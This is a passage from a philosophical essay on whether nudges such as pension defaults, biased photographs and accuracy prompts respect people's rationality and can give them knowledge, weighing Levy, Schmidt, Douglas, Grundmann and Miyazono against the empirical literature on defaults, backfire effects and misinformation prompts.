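Piedrahita and Vermaire propose comparing defaults with open recommendations. If defaults worked only as recommendations, they should be no more effective than open ones. Yet opt-out rules have increased the number of registered organ donors more than official appeals have, and enrolling customers in green energy contracts by default can work far better than asking them to join. They suspect that inertia sometimes influences people more than reason does.

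Comparing a default with an appeal is a better test than the size of the default's effect, because the two give roughly the same advice. But the comparison isn't quite fair, since someone persuaded by an appeal must still find the form and fill it in, while someone under an opt-out rule need do nothing. It therefore shows that saving people effort matters, but not how much of a default's effect would remain if the effort were equal. A default may also be a stronger recommendation than an appeal, since a government that enrols everyone has committed itself further than one that only asks. A cleaner experiment would give every new employee a pension form. Half the forms would have 8 per cent already in the contribution box, and the other half would have an empty box beside the words "we recommend 8 per cent".

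*The Limits of Defaults* (White 2021) describes an experiment that comes closer to this. When the default was to donate organs, 82 per cent of participants chose to donate, compared with 42 per cent when the default was not to donate. Among participants who had to choose without a default, 79 per cent donated. Advice alone does not easily explain these results, because in the replication of McKenzie's experiments people treated the absence of a default as a message closer to "don't enrol" than to "enrol". If choices simply followed such messages, the donation rate without a default should have been closer to 42 per cent than to 82. The comparison is rough because it draws on separate studies, but it suggests that something besides advice kept people from donating when the default was not to donate.

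Laziness alone does not fully explain the figures either. Suppose 79 of every 100 people in each group were willing to donate. Under the opt-in rule, 37 of those 79, or nearly half, failed to sign up. Under the opt-out rule, only 3 of the 21 unwilling people, or about one in seven, stayed in. If everyone were equally likely to leave a form alone, these two fractions would be the same. Most people who objected to donating apparently took the trouble to say so. Both explanations can allow for this, since strong feelings can overcome laziness and can also outweigh advice.

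### Endorsement, ease and endowment

The most useful evidence on why defaults work comes from *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), which combined 58 comparisons of opt-out and opt-in rules, covering nearly 74,000 participants. On average, the opt-out rule increased uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by the usual conventions. Where people could only accept or decline, uptake was about 27 percentage points higher under the opt-out rule. The results varied widely. The default had a clear effect in the expected direction in 46 comparisons, no clear effect in ten, and the opposite effect in two.

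To explain the variation, Jachimowicz and colleagues considered three ways a default might work. People may take the default as a recommendation (endorsement), keep it because that saves effort (ease), or treat the preselected option as something they already have, so that changing it feels like a loss (endowment). Two trained raters read each study's design and scored how large a part each mechanism probably played. Effects were 0.32 standard deviations larger for each additional point of endorsement on a scale from 0 to 2. They were 0.31 standard deviations larger in studies where endowment played a part than in those where it didn't. Ease made no detectable difference.

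The result for endorsement supports Levy. So does an earlier finding, which Jachimowicz and colleagues cite, that defaults work less well when people distrust whoever set them. People should care who set a default if they are following it as advice, but have no reason to if they are only avoiding effort. The result for endowment supports neither Levy nor the simple explanation that people are lazy. If Ruth would hate to give up 8 per cent merely because it is already in the box, she is not treating the figure as advice. Levy might say that an established arrangement is evidence of what has worked for others, but this would not justify an attachment to a figure that somebody printed that morning.

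The result for ease is only weak evidence against inertia. A comparison between studies can only detect causes that differ between them. If opting out took a single tick in nearly every study, the wish to avoid effort could have contributed equally to all the effects, and the analysis would have missed it. Jachimowicz and colleagues give a similar warning. Ease varies more outside the laboratory. In Chile, for instance, people could once opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later needed a notarised statement. The scores were also raters' judgements of what participants were probably thinking, and the three factors together left most of the variation unexplained.

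*A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* gives more support to inertia as an explanation. It classes defaults among the interventions that work by changing effort, and finds that they have an average effect of 0.58 standard deviations across 14 results. But whether defaults work by changing effort is the point in dispute, so this figure can't help settle it. The same analysis finds an average effect of 0.67 standard deviations for making an option less convenient, though this estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only five results. An extra step in a procedure usually carries less advice than a default does, so effort can evidently change behaviour a good deal without much of a recommendation.

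People seem to treat defaults as advice, and this seems to make defaults more powerful, but no study here shows that advice accounts for the whole effect. If Ruth signed out of inertia, she may never have formed the belief that 8 per cent was a good figure. Piedrahita and Vermaire think many defaults work like this, influencing what people do without first changing what they believe. Ruth does have a practical reason to leave the number alone, since it saves her the bother of crossing it out, but that reason is tiny compared with the difference the number will make to her retirement.

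### How large the effects really are

Defaults are unusually effective, but researchers disagree about whether most other nudges have much effect. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies of nudges of all kinds and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. They found signs of publication bias but did not correct that average for it.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data. Their method averages over several statistical models of how results might come to be missing, giving the most weight to those that best predict the published results.

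| Kind of nudge | Average effect before correction | After correction | What the corrected data show |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | Undecided |
| Information, such as clearer labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | Strong evidence of no average effect |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | Moderate evidence of no average effect |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | Undecided |

For all nudges together, the corrected data are about equally likely whether or not there is an average effect, so they provide no evidence for or against one. The title of Maier and colleagues' paper is easy to misread on this point. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the average rose to 0.11 and the data slightly favoured an effect.

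In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three other corrections to the data and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They stress that the true effects probably vary a great deal. They are generally pessimistic but make an exception for defaults, citing an analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues. That analysis looked for publication bias in studies of defaults and found that, if anything, large effects were missing. But Jachimowicz and colleagues warned that one of their tests is unreliable when results vary as much as these do. Defaults probably work, although 0.68 may be too high.

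Later work has mostly reached similar conclusions. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes an analysis that pooled 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies, and found no clear average effect after correction. *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* reports an average effect of 8.7 per cent in academic studies and 1.4 per cent in trials by nudge units.

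Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that the original average is meaningless with or without a correction. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that such different interventions cannot all have the same effect, so an average doesn't show the effect of any particular one. This seems right, and it matters here because we have to judge each nudge separately to tell whether its effect matches the evidence it gives. An average close to zero is partly reassuring, since an influence that changes few choices cannot be leading many people astray, but those few people could still be like Tom. Defaults leave the most room for overreaction because they change the most choices.

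### Defaults with a good or bad record

In *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness*, Forsgren, Mandl and Karreskog Rehbinder (2025) tested more directly whether people adjust to how good a default is. About 300 participants played 40 rounds of a game in which they chose one of three shapes. Each shape had a price, and its value depended on its area, so a player could work out the best choice by looking carefully. One shape was preselected in every round. After each choice, players saw what all three shapes would have earned them.

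The preselected shape was usually the best one for some players and rarely the best one for others, but nobody told the players this. In 12 rounds mixed in among the others, the computer preselected a shape at random. The researchers used only these rounds to measure how strongly each player now followed the default.

Players chose the default more often if it had been right more often. According to the fitted line, players chose it 44 per cent of the time if it had always been right for them, and 28 per cent of the time if it had never been right. If it had been right one time in three, as a random choice would be, they chose it about a third of the time, so on average the default had no effect.

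This is some of the best evidence for Levy, because inertia alone would have made players favour the preselected shape whatever its record. Players did not overreact to that record either. Someone who had seen the default succeed every time and had no other information should have chosen it every time. These players chose it only about 11 percentage points more often than chance, though they could also see the shapes for themselves.

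The conditions were also unusually good for learning. Keeping the default saved only one click, and players had to wait five seconds before submitting any choice. They found out immediately whether the default had been right. The experiment shows that people can learn how much to trust a default, but it doesn't show that they have learned this for pensions, where feedback is slow and practice is rare.

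### Habits that usually work

Levy argues that following a nudge is directly rational because people give evidence roughly the weight it deserves. If inertia explains part of the effect of defaults, his defence does not cover that part. Gigerenzer makes the weaker claim that following a nudge is ecologically rational, which requires only that the habit works reliably in its usual setting.

Andreas Schmidt developed a similar defence in *Getting Real on Rationality* (2019), which Douglas describes in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*. On this account, a way of deciding is rational in an environment to the extent that it lets a person with a particular psychology reliably achieve her ends there, where "reliably" means that it would still work if the circumstances were slightly different. A rational way of deciding can be automatic,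 ignore relevant information and settle for a good enough option. Schmidt concludes that nudges need not exploit irrationality and can even make people more rational by fitting the environment to the way they think.

Levy objects that this concedes too much. On his reading of Schmidt, nudges lead people to good results through a process that depends little on what makes an option worth choosing.

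The weaker defence has the clear advantage of covering inertia. Suppose Ruth leaves every default alone out of laziness, and her employer sets its defaults carefully. Her habit serves her well, so on Schmidt's account she decides rationally even if she never thinks of the figure as advice. Tom has the same habit and the same employer, but because of his loan the habit serves him badly in this case. Whether he too decides rationally depends on how well the habit serves him in general.

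Pollution removes this advantage. In the earlier example, once hostile designers outnumbered honest ones, a person who always kept the default would do worse than someone who tossed a coin. On Schmidt's account, her habit would then no longer be rational, even if nothing in her own mind had changed. Levy can say that she is still reasoning well from misleading evidence, as long as she has no sign that the designers have changed. Levy's account is better than Schmidt's at explaining why people who have been misled are not to blame, but worse at explaining why they still need help.

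On Schmidt's account, whether a habit is rational also depends on how one describes the setting. Keeping defaults may be a good habit for pension forms at large firms, a poor one for travel websites with preselected insurance, and a middling one for forms in general. Ruth has a single habit, but it counts as rational under some of these descriptions and irrational under others. Douglas raises the same difficulty about food. Choosing whatever is at eye level might serve people well if shops put popular products there, but not if they arrange shelves to save time on restocking.

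A defender could reply that pollution is a reason to nudge, since the old habit of following defaults would work again if the defaults were better. This is true, and it brings Schmidt's position close to Levy's epistemic engineering. But the defence then justifies a nudge only where the designer is reliable, and people who cannot tell whether the designer is reliable can take no reassurance from it.

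### Douglas's thirst drug

Douglas thinks that both defences may prove too much. If they show that nudges treat people as rational, they may show the same about some neurointerventions, which change a person's brain directly rather than through what she perceives. He is interested in those imposed without consent, such as court-ordered drugs that suppress sexual desire in some offenders. Many people object to these because they seem not to treat the offender as a rational person.

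Douglas's test case is a prison cafeteria so cool that prisoners drink too little. The staff spray the air with a hormone that the body also produces when dehydrated. It makes the prisoners thirstier, and some drink water they would otherwise have left. The staff have told the prisoners about the spray, but there is nowhere else to eat. Douglas compares this with an ordinary nudge, in which the staff put the healthiest food at eye level.

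Schmidt's defence seems to cover the spray as well as the food. The habit of drinking when thirsty generally serves people well, and the hormone makes it serve these prisoners better. One might object that a hormone works through bodily processes, which are neither rational nor irrational. Douglas answers that every influence does so at some stage, since even a spoken argument has to make the eardrum vibrate. Looking only at how the influence ends doesn't help either, because a prisoner might notice that he is thirsty, think about whether he wants a drink, and decide that he does.

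A more promising reply is that the staff give the prisoners no reason to drink, whereas nudges do give reasons. This is Levy's view, but Douglas doubts that it holds for food at eye level. He distinguishes seeing a recommendation from recognising one. Suppose someone takes every receipt she finds on the pavement as advice to visit the shop that issued it. Even when somebody has dropped a receipt as a recommendation, she hasn't recognised it as one, because she would have taken it as advice anyway. Customers who take the food at eye level may also fail to recognise a recommendation if they would respond in the same way to an accidental arrangement.

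Douglas supports this with a study by Floor Kroese and colleagues of a similar food display, in which only 3 of 91 customers correctly identified the nudge. The nudge worked equally well whether or not the researchers explained its purpose. *Emotion Beyond Bias* likewise concludes that disclosure doesn't affect how susceptible people are to nudges, but that whether they already wanted the option does. The evidence from disclosure is ambiguous, however, because customers who already assume that a shop wants to sell them whatever is at the front learn little when someone confirms it. Researchers would learn more by telling some customers that the arrangement was random and seeing whether the effect disappeared.

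Douglas suggests a looser idea of giving reasons that Levy could use instead. On this idea, a nudge gives someone a reason if it expresses that she has a reason to do something, and if her response depends to some extent on whether she does. Douglas knew of no evidence that people are typically sensitive in this way. The later experiment by Forsgren and colleagues provides some for defaults, since players followed the preselected shape more when it had worked better for them. But the spray could also count as giving a reason under the looser idea. The staff release it because they think the prisoners have reason to drink, and the hormone might work best on those who are most dehydrated.

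Levy's best way to exclude the spray is to insist on recognition after all. A prisoner who missed the announcement and never noticed the spray would get just as thirsty as the others, so its effect does not depend on his believing that anyone is advising him. Ruth's response to a default does depend on such a belief, to the extent that she keeps the figure because she thinks somebody competent chose it. But this reply defends only the part of a nudge's effect that comes from endorsement, not the part that comes from inertia, and it may do little to defend placing food at eye level.

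Schmidt cannot use this reply, because his account doesn't require anyone to recognise advice. He could instead accept Douglas's conclusion. That is easier to do for this drug, which restores a signal that the cold had weakened, than for a drug that removed an offender's sexual desire. If the offender badly wanted to stay out of prison, the second drug might also help him achieve his ends, and Schmidt would need some further reason to deny that it made the offender more rational.

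Either of them could also say that the spray is wrong on other grounds. Douglas allows that it may violate the prisoners' right to control what happens to their bodies, a right that a printed figure on a pension form does not violate. This would explain why the spray seems so much worse than the food display, even if both treat people as rational. If so, an influence can treat someone as rational and still wrong her, and a defender who says this about the spray could not show that a nudge wrongs no one just by showing that it gives people reasons.

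## Nudging beliefs towards the truth

A pension default can change how much Ruth saves without changing her beliefs, but epistemic pollution harms people through their beliefs. If Ruth thinks the fund manager's comparison site is independent, somebody has to convince her that it isn't, and she may not trust whoever tries. Levy's epistemic engineering therefore relies on doxastic nudges, which aim to change what people believe. Critics can object that such a nudge bypasses a person's reasoning even when it leads her to the truth, and they can doubt whether the resulting belief is justified.

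### Nudges to reason

Levy (2017), in *Nudges in a post-truth world*, defends "nudges to reason", which change people's minds by making them more responsive to genuine evidence. His main proposal is that anyone who wants to correct a false rumour should look for an authoritative source that shares the audience's politics or would prefer the rumour to be true. Often the same source meets both conditions. If a well-known opponent of a health reform debunks a myth about it, other opponents are likely to listen, especially if a news outlet that also opposes the reform reports the correction as fact.

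The proposal draws on American experiments. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler tested corrections of myths about President Obama's policies. When a liberal channel reported a correction from a liberal think tank, conservatives came to think worse of Obama. When the channel and the think tank were both conservative, the correction worked. Adam Berinsky found that Republicans who corrected myths about Obama's health reform persuaded both liberals and conservatives.

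Levy argues that paying attention to the source of evidence is part of reasoning. This answers a possible objection that evidence has the same weight whoever presents it, so choosing the messenger exploits a weakness. Even young children are reluctant to believe anyone who has been wrong before, and older children consider how often that person has been wrong. Levy thinks that adults treat shared politics as a sign of goodwill. He also thinks they are right to give extra weight to people who speak against their own interests, because people usually demand stronger evidence before they accept something unwelcome.

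Some invented figures show how much a source's attitude to a rumour can matter. Suppose the rumour is as likely to be true as false. Sources who dislike it call it false 90 per cent of the time when it is false and 60 per cent of the time when it is true. For sources who like it, the corresponding figures are 40 and 5 per cent. A listener who hears a source call the rumour false should be 60 per cent confident that it is false if the source dislikes it, and 89 per cent confident if the source likes it.

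But Levy advises people to look for such a source, and the search affects how strong the correction is as evidence. Suppose an official asks 20 people who like the rumour and publicises any who will call it false. If they decide independently, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will do so even if the rumour is true. A listener who knew only that at least one of the 20 had called it false should be about 61 per cent confident that it is false. If she doesn't know about the search, she will be 89 per cent confident, and the nudge will have moved her much further than the evidence justifies.

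Another weakness of the argument for using like-minded sources is that shared politics may indicate goodwill but is weak evidence of competence, and partisan outlets depend on the same trust when they spread rumours. Levy counts a process as part of reasoning if it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation. He expects mental mechanisms that evolved to handle information to meet this standard, but admits that they may do so only in the settings they evolved for. Trusting one's own side may have worked better in small groups, where people knew one another, than it does with television channels.

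Levy doesn't claim that every nudge towards the evidence engages reasoning. Some mental alarms go off far too often because, for our ancestors, missing a danger was much worse than a false alarm. A nudge that triggered such an alarm might happen to make someone respond better to the evidence, but Levy would not defend it as an appeal to that person's reason.

### Keeling's objection

Keeling (2017), in *Autonomy, Nudging and Post-Truth Politics*, argues that a nudge can engage someone's reasoning and still fail to respect her autonomy. In his view, critics of nudges care about bypassing reasoning because it is evidence of a kind of deceit, but people can also be deceived through their reasoning. He imagines someone choosing between A and B, with only two relevant facts. If she knew either fact alone, she ought to choose A, but if she knew both, she ought to choose B. Anyone who tells her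 only one fact can rely on her to reason her way to the wrong option. The official who doesn't mention asking 20 people does something similar.

Keeling also imagines a law requiring a newspaper to print some arguments for policies that its side opposes, so that readers become more open to other evidence. He thinks the law would fail to respect those readers. Because people can weigh reasons, he argues, others ought to treat them as if they had chosen their newspaper for good reasons, even if many haven't. Lawmakers who passed such a law would instead be assuming that readers can't judge for themselves which sources to use.

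Levy (2017), in *Nudges to reason*, replies that Keeling has shown at most that some uses of these nudges threaten autonomy. People can deceive one another with arguments as well as nudges, so the possibility of deceit doesn't make nudges especially suspicious, as critics claim they are. The newspaper law involves no deceit unless the government keeps it secret. Readers can skip the extra articles, and if unwanted information is disrespectful, so is an unwanted argument.

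Levy is right about the readers. Keeling's standard is far too strict, because it would make it disrespectful to offer anyone evidence from outside her usual sources. The law does coerce the newspaper's editors, but Keeling's complaint is not about them. His example of the two facts is more useful, because it gives nudgers a rule. An official who finds a sympathetic source should also say how many others declined to support the correction. If the correction persuades people only when they don't know this, it is not making them more responsive to the evidence.

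### The backfire effect in later studies

Levy began his 2017 paper with experiments in which corrections seemed to strengthen false beliefs, a result known as the backfire effect. In the most famous experiment, Nyhan and Reifler showed people a mock news story quoting President Bush, who implied that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Some versions added an official report that Iraq had none. Conservatives who read the correction believed in the weapons more firmly than conservatives who didn't.

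Later studies have cast doubt on the backfire effect. Nyhan and Reifler found it in 2005, but when they repeated the test in 2006, the correction worked on conservatives. *Processing political misinformation* describes this and reports two further experiments, in which people's belief in false political claims stayed below its original level after a correction. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated an earlier study in which correcting vaccine myths had apparently backfired. It used more reliable measures and questioned people before the correction, immediately afterwards and a week later, but did not reproduce the effect.

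Some psychologists had also suspected that repeating a myth to correct it would make it more familiar and therefore more believable. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) say there is little evidence for this. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) complains that later research and media coverage exaggerated his original finding. He says researchers increasingly agree that corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate.

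This does little harm to Levy's philosophical argument. He had told Keeling that the backfire effect only illustrated the problem, and that there was plenty of other evidence that people resist unwelcome facts. But it weakens the practical case for his proposal, since ordinary corrections work better than he supposed. *Processing political misinformation* also found that the source of a correction mattered less than the researchers had expected. Republicans who didn't support Donald Trump seemed to change their minds most when the correction came from a Republican, but the researchers had not predicted this and wanted someone to repeat the test. They also suggested that their corrections may not have been unwelcome enough to Republicans to reproduce Berinsky's result.

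### Alicia and the party leader

Some nudges clearly do bypass reasoning. In *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, Grundmann argues that even these can give people knowledge. In his example, John, a charismatic party leader, has committed a murder, and a court has convicted him on overwhelming evidence. Members of his party have this evidence but are too loyal to accept the verdict. Alicia, the court's public relations manager, decides to counter this bias with another. She presents the trial so that John seems unpleasant and suspicious, and picks photographs in which he looks ugly. Most of the members, including one called Mia, come to believe he is guilty.

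Mia's belief is true, and she has good evidence for it, but she doesn't hold it because of that evidence. She has relied on what psychologists call the affect heuristic, in which people answer a hard question (is he guilty?) by answering an easier one (do I like him?). Whether she *knows* that John is guilty depends on what knowledge requires:

| What knowledge requires | Does Mia know? |
|---|---|
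| A belief that rests on good evidence (evidentialism) | No, because she believes it out of dislike |
| A belief that comes from the believer's own competence (virtue theories) | No, because it comes from a bias |
| A safe method, if her method is to trust her feelings about people in the news | No, because this could easily have misled her |
| A safe method, if her method is to follow Alicia's lead | Yes, because Alicia steers people only towards the truth |

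Grundmann calls a method safe if it produces only true beliefs, both in the actual situation and in any that could easily have arisen. He accepts the last answer in the table, so he needs to show that Alicia can be part of Mia's method even though Mia knows nothing about her.

He argues for this with a story about a clock. Russell comes downstairs at exactly 8:15 every morning and reads the time from an old clock. The clock works normally on even days of the month, but on odd days a demon stops it at 8:15 and restarts it later. Russell always gets the right time, but Grundmann thinks he knows it only on even days, because on odd days the clock would have shown 8:15 whenever he came down. Nothing in Russell's mind differs between the two kinds of day, so his method must include the clock. Grundmann admits that not everyone shares his intuition.

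In the same way, Mia's method can include Alicia if Alicia knows the facts, wants people to believe the truth, and nudges them systematically and effectively. If Alicia tossed a coin to decide whether to steer people towards the truth or away from it, nobody she influenced would gain knowledge. Grundmann applies similar reasoning to justified belief, using the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. He says his conclusion depends on these disputed theories, and adds that Mia must have no undefeated evidence against her belief.

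That last condition makes Mia's knowledge fragile. If she discovered why Alicia chose those photographs, she would have good reason to doubt the belief they gave her. She could keep her knowledge only if she also learned that Alicia treats only the guilty this way, or if she looked at the evidence.

### Attempts to bring the evidence back in

Matheson and Joly Chock (2021), in a reply also called *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, think Grundmann's theory makes knowledge too easy. On that theory, a reliable nudger could give people knowledge of things they had no reason to believe. They compare such people with Norman, from a well-known example by the philosopher Laurence BonJour. Norman has reliable powers of clairvoyance but doesn't know it. When he suddenly becomes convinced that the president is in New York, he is right, but from his own point of view this is an accident.

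They suggest that Mia could have knowledge even if evidentialism is true, and defend this in two ways. On some theories, a person's belief rests on her evidence as long as she thinks the evidence supports it, whatever caused the belief. If the nudge also led Mia to think that the trial evidence was convincing, her belief would rest on that evidence. Other theories require the evidence to be a cause of the belief, but it need not be the only cause. Perhaps the evidence had almost convinced Mia that John was guilty, and the photographs then led her to believe it.

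Piedrahita and Vermaire deny that believing one's evidence is strong is enough for knowledge. They imagine a juror who believes that a defendant is guilty because the prosecution has skilfully exploited the juror's racism. The same prejudice makes him think that the evidence in court is strong. He doesn't know that the defendant is guilty, even if the evidence really is strong and these prosecutors use such appeals only against guilty people. Since the appeals would then reliably lead to true beliefs, the example also counts against Grundmann's reliable nudger.

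They are also unconvinced by the idea of tipping the balance. A bias may do no harm when someone's evidence would have convinced her anyway. A person who always suspects thieves still knows that someone picked her pocket if she sees it on security footage. But if she would have remained undecided without the bias, the evidence alone did not persuade her.

Replying to his critics, Grundmann (2021) points out that the evidence plays no part in causing Mia's belief. The photographs would have convinced her even if she had known nothing about the trial. This seems to settle Mia's case as he describes it, but not the case of someone whom the evidence had partly persuaded. Grundmann also says that Norman has reason to treat his own conviction as a hunch, which would explain why Norman's belief isn't justified.

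Matheson and Joly Chock also ask what would happen if Alicia's coverage convinced Mia but almost nobody else. The nudging would then be ineffective, so on Grundmann's theory Mia would lack knowledge because of how other people had reacted. Grundmann replies that this can be reasonable. If someone happens to read a stopped clock only when it is right, she doesn't know the time, partly because the clock misleads other people. The comparison is imperfect, because a stopped clock gives people false beliefs, whereas a failed nudge may leave their beliefs unchanged. His other suggestion, to assess the nudging's reliability separately for each person, is better.

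### Whether Mia received testimony

Levy needs far fewer steps to explain how nudges can give people knowledge. If nudges are implicit testimony, people can learn from them as they learn from anything else others tell them. He replied to Grundmann in 2021 that even the affect heuristic fits this account, because people who trust their gut feelings rely on a kind of testimony from themselves.

Grundmann objects that this is only a metaphor. If Mia relies on her dislike of John, she may have a useful cue, but she doesn't have a reason to think he committed a murder. If she relies on her opinion that he is guilty, she must already have formed that opinion. Grundmann is too quick to deny that feelings can be evidence, since dislike sometimes reflects things a person has noticed but can't put into words. But Mia's dislike comes from photographs that Alicia picked because they were ugly, which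 have no bearing on whether John killed anyone.

Levy could say instead that Mia takes the hostile coverage as a sign that the court thinks John is guilty. But she didn't believe the court when it convicted him, so it is hard to see why a hint from it should persuade her.

Grundmann's other counterexamples are less convincing. He cites an experiment by Solomon Asch, in which people had to say which of three lines was the same length as another. When the experimenter's accomplices all gave an obviously wrong answer, the real participants agreed with them 37 per cent of the time. Grundmann infers that social pressure is at work, because people who were responding to reasons would have trusted their eyes. But when several people contradict what someone sees, she has a reason to doubt her eyesight, just as she would have a reason to doubt her arithmetic if they contradicted her sums. And a person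 who repeats a wrong answer to avoid embarrassment may not believe it. Grundmann calls his judgement tentative and agrees that settling the dispute requires more research into how nudges work.

### Enabling nudges

Piedrahita and Vermaire think a nudge can lead to knowledge without help from any of these theories. Suppose someone has good evidence for a belief and would normally accept it, but is easily distracted. Ada introduces an irrelevant distraction that would stop her from believing it, but Zuzu removes it before it has any effect, and the person forms the belief because of her evidence. Zuzu has made her more likely to believe the truth but hasn't given her any new reason to, so this counts as a nudge on the Normative View. She was lucky that Zuzu intervened, but her belief can still be knowledge, just as someone who is lucky to avoid a shortage of oxygen before doing her homework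 can still know the answers.

They call nudges of this kind enabling nudges. There need not be an Ada, since many distractions arise by accident.

Alicia could have tried such a nudge. Suppose the court's reports of the trial had always carried John's flattering official portrait, which made it hard for Leo, an undecided voter, to think of him as a murderer. Alicia drops the portrait and changes nothing else. Leo reads about the evidence again and concludes that John is guilty. If the evidence had pointed to John's innocence, dropping the portrait would not have led Leo to think him guilty. The ugly photographs would have turned Mia against John just as effectively if he had been innocent.

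This kind of nudge supports autonomy even if Levy is wrong about how nudges work. The absence of a portrait is not a reason to think anyone guilty, and Leo need not take it as a recommendation. The evidence convinces him, and if someone asks why he believes John is guilty, he can give the true explanation. His belief also satisfies the evidentialist and the virtue theorist, who both deny that Mia has knowledge.

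Some of Levy's nudges to reason may also work in this way. A conservative who hears a correction from a conservative channel may stop worrying about the messenger and consider the evidence. That would help her reason well even if the channel's politics were no evidence of whether the correction was true.

Enabling nudges are not automatically acceptable. Piedrahita and Vermaire accept that such nudges can be patronising and may deprive people of chances to develop useful skills. The designer also has to judge correctly what is a distraction. The nudges can help only people who would respond to the evidence once the distraction was removed. Mia's loyalty to John does not depend on a portrait, so removing it would probably have made no difference to her.

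### Miyazono's two conditions

The philosopher Kengo Miyazono accepts that nudged beliefs are often irrational and asks when a nudge might be justifiable anyway. He proposes two conditions that are enough if a nudge meets both:

- The person is more likely to form a true belief with the nudge than without it.
- She is not more likely to form an irrational belief with the nudge than without it.

Miyazono's main example is a public announcement about a vaccine. Officials can say that 999 people in 1,000 have no severe side effects, or that one person in 1,000 does. They have to choose some wording, and if it will affect people's beliefs either way, choosing the first version makes nobody less rational. The nudge is then justifiable if it also makes people's beliefs more accurate, which he treats as a question for experiments.

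The second condition rules out some nudges that would make beliefs more accurate. Suppose people overestimate how many accidents vaccines have caused. Mentioning a random low number before they estimate might bring their answers closer to the truth, because people's guesses tend to move towards any figure they have just seen. But nobody needed to mention a number, so the nudge would add an irrational influence.

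Alicia's nudging of Mia meets both conditions. Without the nudge, Mia would have kept believing, falsely, that John was innocent. That belief was also irrational, since it came from loyalty and ignored the evidence, so her new belief is no more likely to be irrational. But Alicia's coverage also reaches other readers. A fair-minded person who would have reached the right verdict from the evidence may now reach it because of the photographs. For that reader, the nudge fails the second condition and may also fail the first.

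It is also doubtful whether the two conditions are enough. Suppose a juror irrationally believes that a guilty defendant is innocent because they support the same football club, and the prosecution changes his mind by appealing to his racism. His new belief is true but still irrational, so the appeal meets both conditions. Miyazono could reply that the conditions show only that a nudge is acceptable as a way of improving beliefs, and that other moral objections still apply. But the appeal looks poor even as a way of improving beliefs, because the juror is no better at judging evidence than before. Dropping the portrait also meets both conditions, but it leaves Leo with a rational belief.

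### Asking people to think about accuracy

The best-studied real nudge of this kind is the accuracy prompt, which is meant to reduce the spread of false news online. In a typical experiment, participants see a mixture of true and false headlines and say whether they would share each one. Some participants first judge the accuracy of a single unrelated headline or, in other versions, read a reminder that accuracy matters. Researchers then compare the groups' sharing discernment, which is how much more willing participants are to share true headlines than false ones.

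The prompt is based on the idea that people often share false stories because they aren't thinking about accuracy, not because they believe them. As *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* explains, they could often judge the same stories correctly if asked. A prompt contains no information about which headlines are true, but is meant to direct people's attention to what they already know.

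One research group combined all 20 relevant experiments it had run from 2017 to 2020, regardless of their results. Among the nearly 27,000 participants, prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by about 10 per cent relative to a control group. For example, if people without a prompt were willing to share 30 out of 100 false headlines, people with one would be willing to share about 27.

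Researchers disagreed about whether accuracy prompts work on American conservatives, so two rival teams tested this together. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* reports their analysis of 21 studies with 27,828 participants. The teams analysed the data in 70 ways, and the prompts improved Republicans' or conservatives' sharing discernment in all of them. About half of the analyses suggested that the improvement was slightly smaller for these groups than for others.

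Prompts also have some effect outside the laboratory. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024) describes two randomised trials that delivered prompts as advertisements, one to 33 million Facebook users and the other to about 76,000 Twitter users. The prompts reduced misinformation sharing, with effects about as large as those of ordinary online advertising.

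Levy's argument concerns polluted environments, so it matters whether a nudge still works when much of the news is false. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* reports an experiment in which 12.5, 20 or 50 per cent of the headlines were false. The nudge improved discernment overall, and the researchers found no clear sign that its effect depended on the proportion of false headlines.

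Other results are less encouraging. In one experiment in *Self-certification*, an accuracy prompt did not detectably change discernment, but a media-literacy intervention did. *Good news or bad news* reports that a prompt made high school students much less willing to share headlines, but mainly because they became more cautious about both true and false ones. That effect doesn't seem to be general, since *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders* found that prompts in a more realistic feed improved the quality of the news people shared without reducing their sharing of ordinary social posts.

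There is also some doubt about how inattentive people are. Bell and Buchner (2024), in *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions*, noticed that researchers usually ask people to judge a claim's accuracy "to the best of your knowledge", but ask only whether they would "consider" sharing it. When Bell and Buchner asked whether, to the best of their knowledge, people would share a claim, people distinguished better between accurate and inaccurate claims. The wording of the questions may therefore explain part of the gap between what people believe and what they share. But the new wording may itself have worked as a prompt by reminding people to think about accuracy.

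Of the accounts in this debate, the account of enabling nudges fits the accuracy prompt best. When the prompt works as intended, people act on knowledge they already had. It can also work openly, since people can see exactly what they are being asked to do. It improves what they share more than what they believe, although it helps other people's beliefs by reducing the false stories they see. Levy could add that the prompt implicitly recommends caring about accuracy. That recommendation may be part of how the prompt works, but it can't by itself explain why people become better at choosing between headlines, because it doesn't indicate which ones are false. The students who became more cautious about everything fit the enabling account much less well, because they were no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

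Like other enabling nudges, accuracy prompts seem to do little to counter loyalty. A reanalysis of an experiment in 16 countries found that people were much more willing to share headlines that suited their politics, and that a prompt did not reduce this preference. Mia would probably have shared a story about John's innocence even after a prompt, because she believed it.

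## Whether withholding information damages autonomy

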